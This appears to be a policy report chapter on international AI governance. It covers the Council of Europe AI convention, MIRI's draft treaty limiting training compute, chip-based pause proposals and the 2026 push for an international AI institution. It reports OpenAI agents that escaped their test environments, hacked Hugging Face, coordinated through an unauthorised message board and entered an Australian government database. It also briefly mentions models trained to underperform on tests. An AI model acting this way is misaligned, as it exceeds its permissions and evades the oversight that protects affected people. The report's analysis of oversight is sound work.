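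Both measures also depend on which countries have already joined. The game above has ten equal countries, and Montreal's first members accounted for most of the world's CFC use. In AI, a group without the United States could threaten it with little except the loss of some chipmaking equipment and foreign customers, and would lose a good deal itself by giving up American models and chips. A group without China would have more leverage, but China might prefer to train its own models on its own chips rather than join. Trade measures therefore look better suited to spreading an agreement between Washington and Beijing to other countries than to bringing one about. The offer to those countries could resemble Montreal's, with a share of AI's benefits in place of the fund and a loss of chips for those that refused.

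The AI companies would also have less reason to support a treaty than DuPont did. Limits on CFCs created demand for replacements that the same companies could sell, but a ban on more capable models would not give AI companies a new product. The CIGI plan offers a partial equivalent, because it would lift a ban once safety methods were good enough, which might give companies a reason to invest in those methods.

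## The Council of Europe's AI convention

In 2024, while researchers were proposing framework conventions on AI safety, governments finished the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, and would require members to ensure that AI respects rights they already recognise. The convention does not limit how capable AI may become, and as of December 2026 it had not entered into force.

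Ten Western European states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to protect human rights and democracy. It is separate from the EU and now has forty-six members. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court in Strasbourg that hears complaints under it. Countries outside Europe can join some of its treaties, including the 2001 Convention on Cybercrime.

### Who negotiated it

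In 2019 the Council set up a committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible, and a second committee began work on the text in 2022. All the Council's members took part, along with the EU and eleven non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Only Council members could vote, but Hoxtell, whose study the Global Public Policy Institute republished in March 2026, found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. China and India did not take part, nor did Russia, which the Council had expelled after the invasion of Ukraine.

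The Commission deliberately slowed the talks at first because the EU was still writing its AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. EU governments gave the Commission a negotiating mandate in November 2022, serious bargaining started the following spring, and the negotiators finished in March 2024. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

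Sixty-eight representatives of campaign groups, universities and companies could attend the main meetings, but governments kept them out of the group that wrote the text, partly because negotiating positions had been leaking. Campaigners could not show the group's drafts to their members for comment. Companies had less reason to object to their exclusion. According to Hoxtell, far fewer of their representatives attended after a July 2023 draft made clear that the treaty would not regulate them directly.

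### What members would have to do

If a city used an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, the Council of Europe's (2024) convention would require the country to have rules for assessing risks to people's rights, keeping records and monitoring the system. Applicants would have to receive enough information to contest a decision, and be able to complain to an authority. An independent body would oversee compliance. The convention also sets out general principles, such as equality, privacy and reliability, and requires measures to stop people using AI to undermine courts and elections. A government that considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights has to assess whether to ban it, but can decide not to.

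The convention creates no new human rights. Its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) describes it as a way of applying existing obligations to AI. Most articles require members to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country can comply through laws it already has, and sometimes through administrative guidance alone. A country with good data-protection law and a working appeals system might have to change very little.

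### What the convention leaves out

| Use of AI | Does the convention apply? |
|---|---|
| A city decides who gets housing benefit | Yes |
| A contractor runs border checks for a government | Yes |
| Police investigate an ordinary crime | Yes, unless national security is at stake |
| A company screens job applicants | Each member chooses how to address the risks |
| An intelligence agency monitors messages to protect national security | Members may leave this out |
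| An army selects targets | No |
| A company trains a model that nobody can use yet | No, unless its tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

One of the hardest questions was how to treat private companies. The Commission wanted the convention to cover them unless a country opted out. The United States would accept binding rules only for government bodies and their contractors, because Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI companies and the president could not do so alone. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position.

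Under the compromise, every member must address the risks from private companies' AI and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report accepts voluntary measures, so a government could probably meet its duty with a code of conduct. Critics often describe companies as exempt, which is a slight overstatement. By October 2026, three signatories had made declarations, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU and Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

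On national security, the United States wanted wider coverage. American officials argued that countries such as China could then join only by accepting limits on how their security services used AI. But EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and had not authorised the Commission to negotiate on it. The Americans gave way, so members need not apply the convention to AI that protects their national security, although such uses must still comply with international law.

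The exclusion of defence comes from the Council itself, whose founding statute puts national defence outside its remit. The drafters copied that wording.

Campaigners also wanted duties to begin when developers design a system, but governments feared this would hold back innovation. The convention therefore does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", except for the risky tests shown in the table. Members should still share information about risks that arise in research, "as appropriate".

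The research exclusion matters most for frontier AI. A company could train a model far more capable than any on the market, and the convention would normally not apply until the company made the model available. The convention does not define "made available", so it is unclear whether a model that only the company's staff use would count.

### A conference that can only recommend

When the convention enters into force, its members will form a Conference of the Parties. Within two years of joining, and regularly after that, each member must report on what it has done to carry out the convention. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, hold public hearings, exchange information and help members settle disputes. Its recommendations are not binding, though members should consider them in good faith. It has no fixed timetable for meetings, and members must adopt its rules of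 procedure by consensus within the first year.

The Conference cannot inspect a data centre, demand documents from a company or penalise a member. Members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so none can take another to court without its agreement. The European Court of Human Rights does not enforce the convention either, although Hoxtell expects the court to draw on it when applying existing human rights law to AI.

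The Conference cannot tighten the rules itself, as the members of the Montreal Protocol can. The convention lets it only propose protocols and amendments, though Hoxtell suggests that it might adopt them. The Committee of Ministers would have to approve an amendment, and then every party would have to accept it. A similar rule let Rhode Island block the American import duty in 1782. According to the explanatory report, the amendment procedure is for minor changes, and larger ones are expected to take the form of separate protocols.

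### One ratification out of five

The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch database listed twenty-one signatories but only one ratification, by the EU, which ratified in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). If four more had ratified the next day, the earliest possible date for entry into force would have been 1 February 2027.

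The EU signed for its twenty-seven member states but counts as one party, and it does not count towards the three required Council members because it isn't a member of the Council. None of the twenty-seven has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the nineteen Council members outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

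Ratification was fairly easy for the EU because its AI Act already covered most of the convention's requirements. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. Other signatories have more work to do. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister praised the flexibility the treaty gives governments, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*, but the country still had to complete a legal review and change its national law.

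Portfolio suggests a more self-interested reason for the delay. Entry into force would start the work of the Conference, which could gradually develop shared expectations of what governments must do. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but for now mostly lets governments signal their values. A government gets much of the credit by signing, so it has less reason to go further. This explanation fits the numbers, but ordinary parliamentary delay would produce much the same pattern.

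### Joining, complying and depth

The convention has struggled to attract members so far. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it, and Hoxtell thinks ratification under President Trump is highly unlikely. Hoxtell describes the convention as open to any state, but states that did not help negotiate it, such as China, cannot simply sign. Once the convention is in force, the Committee of Ministers could invite China to join, but only if every existing party agreed.

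Compliance should be much easier, mainly because the duties leave much to each member's judgment. It would be hard to prove that a government had failed to take "appropriate" measures, especially when the main evidence would be its own report.

The convention's duties add little for EU members, but a country with no rules on AI would have to create a way to challenge automated decisions, which could make a real difference to people who lose a benefit or a job because of one. The Council has also developed HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing AI's effects on human rights that countries can use without joining the treaty. A training session on it in June 2025 drew about a hundred participants from thirty countries.

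The negotiators knowingly accepted weaker terms to attract more members. The European Commission and many EU governments thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text, and the AI Act would bind EU members in any case. So far the concessions have brought signatures but very few ratifications. They may still have been reasonable, because the United States had said it could not sign a treaty that covered companies by default. But the United States, the country they were mainly meant to attract, has not become a party.

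### Could it grow into something stronger?

Supporters think a modest start is right. An essay published by Chatham House argues that AI rules need global reach but must let each jurisdiction adapt them to local circumstances, and that the convention meets both needs. Alain Berset, the Council's secretary general, says in a Council brochure that the law has to cover AI that does not exist yet. A duty to protect privacy won't go out of date as quickly as a limit on training compute.

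Hoxtell's main precedent is the Council's Convention on Cybercrime. It opened for signature in November 2001, also needed five ratifications, including three from Council members, and entered into force only in July 2004. It now has about eighty parties, among them the United States and Japan, so a slow start doesn't show that the AI convention has failed. But the cybercrime treaty helps police get electronic evidence from other parties, which becomes more useful as more countries join. The AI convention offers a seat at the Conference, some advice and a better reputation, which seem unlikely to attract countries at the same rate.

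The most common criticism during the negotiations was that companies, which build and run most AI systems, could largely escape the treaty. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that this would send a dangerous signal. For people worried about frontier AI, the bigger problem is that the treaty has no provisions on training very capable models, securing their weights or keeping them under human control. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models come from the AI Act and would exist without the convention. Supporters can fairly reply that the convention was meant for other harms, such as discrimination and unlawful surveillance, which already affect people.

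The preamble allows for further instruments, so members could in theory add a protocol on frontier AI, but having the Council of Europe as host would make this difficult. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the Council's character shaped what the treaty covers. The Council's statute would keep national defence out of any protocol, and China is not part of the organisation. Hoxtell wants the EU to make more of the convention and expects the treaty to coexist with a patchwork of regional laws and voluntary principles. Hoxtell also notes that largely like-minded states found it hard to agree even on these terms.

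The European Parliament seems to want a different agreement for the larger risks. In November 2026, six months after the EU ratified the convention, it voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that calls for, among other things, an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that Parliament wants to model the agreement on nuclear non-proliferation.

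## A draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has drafted a treaty that deals almost entirely with frontier AI, which the Council of Europe's convention barely addresses. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Four members of MIRI's governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025, and a shorter version without the treaty text came out in July 2026. The four want governments to stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The treaty has fifteen articles, and they regard the numbers in it as best guesses that negotiators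 should revise.

### Two governments in charge

Under Article I, members promise not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the treaty treats anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their real purpose.

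Article III creates an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. It decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, such as keeping registers and coordinating inspections, and either Council member can veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

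The Council can also amend the treaty, and an amendment takes effect as soon as its members agree. Other members may attend a review conference every three years but have no vote on amendments. The UN Security Council's permanent members have much less power over the UN Charter, since they can block changes but can't make them alone. The authors argue that a small Council can respond quickly and reflects who leads in AI. But other governments would have to accept in advance whatever the United States and China later agreed on.

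The draft doesn't set a minimum number of ratifications for entry into force. But the Council can't work without both of its founding members, so both would have to ratify.

### One training run

Article IV limits the total computing used to train a model:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a run needs approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

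Suppose a British company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the level of the ban. It has 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit. On the draft's assumptions, each chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the run takes 5 × 10²³ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 500,000 seconds, or about six days. The company would go through these steps:

1. It keeps its chips in a registered data centre, because the treaty covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Moving them takes fourteen days' notice and the technical body's approval.
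2. The British government reports the run before it starts, with the code, the data and an estimate of the computing needed.
3. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Either country can refuse permission.
4. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities.
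5. The technical body may test the finished model to learn whether the limits are still low enough.

The company could later train the model further ("post-training"), but only up to 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using models that existed before the treaty, and the same limit would apply to post-training them. Because the limit applies to each run, the detailed rules would have to stop developers from splitting a large run into several smaller ones.

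The ban would cover training runs far smaller than today's largest. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, the training run would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit. MIRI's team set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods keep making small runs more powerful. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a cap below existing levels, since it made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships.

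### Finding the chips

Article V gives governments 120 days to register every covered group of chips and place it in a monitored site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. An appendix sets out a more gradual timetable:

| H100s in one place | Time to reach the 10²⁴ ban | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
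| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Inspectors would reach all but the largest data centres at about the time the chips there could first have finished a forbidden training run. The largest could finish one within hours, so governments would need to find them and prepare before the treaty took effect. The timetable also gives the smallest groups of chips two years, which contradicts the 120 days in Article V.

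Under Article VI, inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they can't monitor must stop making AI chips. This is one of the more practical parts of the plan, because few companies make advanced chips or the machines and memory they require. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

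*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that chips already sold are harder to trace. MIRI's team estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A government that hid one per cent of the lower figure would have 1,000 chips, enough to complete a forbidden training run in twelve days.

### Limits on research

Better training methods have been cutting the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, little enough that anyone could train it without permission. Limits on computing would therefore work for only a few years unless research were also limited.

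Article VIII would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would allow some of this research under supervision and prohibit the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

The paper calls research limits "controversial and normally a bad idea" but says there is no alternative. Its main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about atomic weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works outside government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from describing the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case.

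To enforce the limits, Article IX lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom only hundreds are essential. Governments could also pay some researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

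But AI systems can now do some of this research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes software that would scan what people ask AI models to do and flag forbidden work. The software would run only on monitored chips. Because AI systems may need few chips to do research, inspectors would have to find nearly every chip. A government could also develop a method in secret and use it on its monitored chips. Inspectors could spot such a method in the code because it wouldn't be on the list of approved techniques.

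The draft assumed that existing models were too weak to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. The drafters warned that if models strong enough to do so existed, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. The assumption seemed reasonable in August 2025, but a year later *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, described AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development.

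### Inspections borrowed from chemical weapons

The draft borrows more of its procedures for handling suspected cheating from the Chemical Weapons Convention than from any other treaty. The convention opened for signature in 1993, entered into force in 1997 and now has 193 members. Members must destroy their chemical weapons and accept inspections by an organisation in The Hague.

The convention is a useful model for AI because it closely regulates private industry. Many chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. A member country must declare any plant that makes or uses more than a tonne of it a year, and inspectors can routinely visit plants that handle more than ten tonnes. MIRI's two training limits work in a similar way, leaving small training runs unrestricted and putting larger ones under supervision. The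 United States had to pass a law in 1998 to make its companies comply with the convention.

Any member of the convention can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspected country has no right to refuse, and the organisation's council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours.

The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1984. When the Soviet Union accepted three years later, the Americans began to worry about their own secret sites. The final text lets the inspected country cover sensitive equipment and delay entry for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country. The 1998 American law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty has no such exception. No government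 has ever requested a challenge inspection.

Article X of the AI draft allows faster inspections, but they are easier to block. Countries must open a suspected site within 24 hours and can each face up to twenty inspections a year. But the Council must approve every inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto the inspections that matter most, those of their own data centres. A simple fix would be to deny Council members a vote on inspections of their own territory.

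Without that change, each country would depend on its own satellites and spies. Members promise not to obstruct these, in language taken from the 1972 missile defence treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The draft also protects whistleblowers and requires members to offer them and their families asylum.

### Which checks are ready

The simplest checks could start almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most other checks need years of research first, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

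| Check | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Whether registered chips are still there | Ready, if governments allow access |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Data centres with more than about 10,000 chips | Ready |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Breaches that people know about | Ready |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups can't easily train one model together | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
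| A secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing | Up to two years to design and test one version |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether a data centre's records are true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

Slow connections help because training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does. But Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

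The hardest task is to detect secret model training in a data centre that is supposedly answering users' questions. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three possible solutions. Inspectors could account for more than 95 per cent of the computing, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or repeat enough of the work to leave almost no room for hidden data. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Article VII requires owners to switch off chips that the technical body can't check, so many ordinary AI services could be shut down if verification starts slowly.

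### What a treaty can measure

The team would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A limit on computing applies before a dangerous model exists, and inspectors can estimate the computing used from the number of chips and the hours they run. Chips are even easier to count, but limiting them would also restrict harmless uses.

The main weakness of a limit on training computing is that a model can do better if it spends longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴, which is MIRI's limit, if the developer uses more computing afterwards. It also finds that no existing rule that uses a training threshold, including the EU's, imposes any duty on this later computing. According to Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the effect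 on regulation depends on whether companies use the extra computing to serve customers or to train better models. MIRI's limits cover training that changes a model, but not the computing spent on customers' questions.

A treaty could instead ban AI systems with specific abilities, such as copying themselves without help or carrying out cyberattacks above a certain level. Finke finds this attractive because it targets the danger directly, but doubts that anyone can yet define the levels well enough to prevent cheating. A company might also train a model to do badly on the tests. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

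Another possible yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A treaty could set a series of perplexity limits and require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

A lower perplexity means better predictions. Suppose a model reads a sentence and gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next. Its perplexity is (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Measuring perplexity would account for better algorithms, which a computing limit does not. Developers can also forecast perplexity from small training runs much more accurately than they can forecast particular abilities.

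But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, which is a serious problem for a treaty that limits it. Companies that reached the limit would probably turn to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it far more capable without improving its predictions of text. Perplexity might still be useful alongside a computing limit, as a warning that algorithms have improved.

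### Force and exit

If a country or company seems to be building superintelligence, members should normally begin with trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII allows them to sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. They must publish their reasons and stop once the threat has ended, and other members promise not to retaliate. The drafters wrote these powers into the treaty because they think open threats deter better and clear rules may prevent abuse.

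The legal basis for using force is doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members could agree among themselves not to retaliate, but a country that never joined would keep all its rights. The threat of force would also do little to deter the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons.

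The treaty has no end date. A member may leave on twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but must first hand over or disable all its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines. Even after leaving, it would face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. A country determined to leave seems unlikely to give up its data centres first. The drafters recognise this difficulty and cite North Korea, which kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They suggest stronger measures, such as switches that let each superpower shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

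Under Finke's proposal, the limits would expire after five years by default. During that time, a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing them. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, changing the limits takes consensus, so either superpower could keep them in place indefinitely.

MIRI's team suggests lifting the limits after years of success in keeping AI under control, wide agreement among experts and the creation of a single, globally monitored AI project. Finke finds problems with the obvious tests for when to lift them. An expert panel might be more or less cautious than governments, and a country whose participation in the global project was required could keep the treaty in force by staying out. If the test was a period without accidents, someone could cause one on purpose.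 An expiry date avoids these arguments for a while, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race again.

### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026, a group of more than two dozen researchers proposed a different way to enforce a pause. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. The old chips would gradually go out of use. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, three members of the group, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, argue that this "hardwired pause" could last a decade or more.

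Simple versions of these chips already exist. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one by the start-up Taalas that has a small Meta model built permanently into its circuits. Few companies want such a chip while better models keep appearing, but a pause would remove that problem.

The hardwired pause would need less constant inspection than MIRI's plan, because the chips would prevent most training. It also aims only to stop models well beyond today's best. Training one would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months, which is much harder to hide than the 1,000 chips that could break MIRI's limit in twelve days. But the hardwired pause would let everyone keep today's most capable models, which MIRI's team would rather nobody had trained. The two plans also conflict, because MIRI's ban on designing more efficient AI chips would probably cover inference-only chips.

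Better algorithms could also undermine this plan. If the compute needed for training kept falling by two thirds a year, a run that takes 10²⁷ FLOP would need only about 1.7 × 10²² after ten years, and sixteen H100s could finish it in under two weeks. A pause would slow this progress, because researchers test new methods by training models, but wouldn't stop it. In the English version of their article, published by Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues concede that the pause might fail without a thorough count of existing chips. They also warn that today's leading AI companies could become monopolists unless governments regulate them.

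### What the authors concede

Closed states are the biggest worry. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. MIRI's team thinks intelligence agencies would notice a large AI project, but accepts that a small one might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Whistleblowers may help, because people working on a secret project might fear superintelligence. But they would take a far greater risk in China than in the United States, and asylum helps only people who can get out.

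The technical body could also become dangerous, because it would know where the world's AI chips are, help track researchers and decide which ideas people may publish. Fist and colleagues would avoid any new regulator that a small group of companies could use to its own advantage. MIRI's team admits that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argues that superintelligence in private hands could give one to ten people control over the most powerful technology in history. That comparison depends on superintelligence being close and controllable, and someone who doubts either has much less reason to accept the surveillance.

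The authors accept that the treaty would also forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. Allowing people to keep using current models would reduce the loss, but not for patients whom a better model might have helped. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of even a much milder slowdown would outweigh the drawbacks.

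The authors also say that the political will for their treaty does not exist, so they outline a path in stages. It begins with a joint declaration by the two presidents and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on vital infrastructure. Secure channels between officials would follow, then confidential reports on powerful AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, but they have not agreed on any limit.

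## The campaign for an international AI institution in 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of twenty states and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI. The United States argued against global governance of AI. China supported a new organisation but would not slow its own development. Governments signed two more declarations in November, and neither went as far as the September one.

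### Warnings before the UN meeting

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A UN scientific panel published an account of the attack in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics, which gave Australia a direct interest in how an American company tests its models.

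Employees of AI companies were worried too, and some signed a letter on pacing the frontier. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could have severe consequences if its development did not slow down. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, gave a similar warning on social media. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began calling other leaders. He argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

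Campaigners had been asking for binding rules for at least a year. In September 2025 a group of scientists, former politicians and others urged governments to agree on enforceable "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, a deadline that governments now look certain to miss. That October the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. In July 2026 Nobel laureates and former heads of state adopted a declaration in Rome on AI and nuclear war (IPS, 2026).

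### Twenty states and the European Commission

Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched their appeal in New York on 21 September, at the start of the UN General Assembly's busiest week. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

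Twenty states signed the original call, though news reports gave the number of signatories as 20, 21 or 22. The text has 22 names, but one is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and two are Finland's president and prime minister. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), published by the Finnish presidency, also gives the number as twenty. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave it as 21 a day later, probably by counting Finland twice. The call remains open, so the number may have grown since.

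| Region | States that signed at the launch |
|---|---|
| EU members | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain |
| Rest of Europe | Iceland, Moldova, Norway, Türkiye |
| Asia and the Middle East | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Elsewhere | Australia, Canada |

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India, Italy and Poland were absent. None of the signatories has a frontier AI company to regulate at home. The EU can regulate American models sold in its market, but only eight of its twenty-seven members signed.

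The three functions require very different amounts of authority. An institution can set standards without any power to enforce them. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors to data centres or only helping governments develop tests. Convening states needs little authority, but somebody has to notice that a model has crossed a threshold, and nobody has agreed on the thresholds, though perplexity limits are one candidate. This function resembles the trigger in MacAskill's one-month convention, except that no country would have promised to pause while the states talked.

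Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding and creates neither an agency nor a global testing regime. The call also does not ask anyone to slow down or stop.

Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also preferred an agency like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea just for its link to the UN. Støre hoped that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the G20 would take it up, because they are more focused than the UN. Both leaders gave these views to Politico, as DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* recounts. The G20 includes the United States and China, but only five of the twenty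 signatories. It also has no treaty or permanent staff, so its members could agree to found an agency but would have to create it outside the G20.

AlgorithmWatch, which had criticised the Council of Europe's convention, objected that the leaders were wasting time. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States should enforce existing AI and hacking laws now, and that the threat of prison or billion-dollar fines would quickly end the companies' irresponsible behaviour. This seems right for cases like the Hugging Face attack, which had a known developer and an identifiable victim. Enforcement would do much less about a Chinese company, or about an accident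 too serious for punishment afterwards to help.

### The sovereignty objection

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France chaired it and argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to learn how to carry out cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier he had told the Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

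The Security Council could in principle go beyond discussing AI and impose binding rules. In 2004 it ordered every UN member to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require all governments to report AI incidents, without needing ratification. But the United States or China could veto it.

There are good reasons for the American position. A UN agency would probably give each country one vote, so governments with no frontier companies could restrict the few that exist and bear little of the cost. Its officials would not answer to American voters. Foreign inspectors might learn secrets that help American companies or the military stay ahead. A worldwide regulator could make a serious mistake, and no country would be free to show that another approach works better.

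Kratsios's sovereignty objection is weaker against an agreement that the United States negotiates and ratifies itself. Governments exercise their sovereignty when they sign treaties, and the Senate accepted international inspections of American chemical plants in 1997. Other countries also have sovereignty to protect. Australians had no say in how OpenAI tested the agent that entered their government's database, and American policy largely determines whether such an incident happens again. The objection also does not rule out bilateral deals, and the United States agreed to one with China that same week.

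At home, President Trump relies on September's "morally binding" accord with six companies. It lets the government act without foreign approval, but any of the companies can break its commitments. Trump said that month he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### China's proposed organisation

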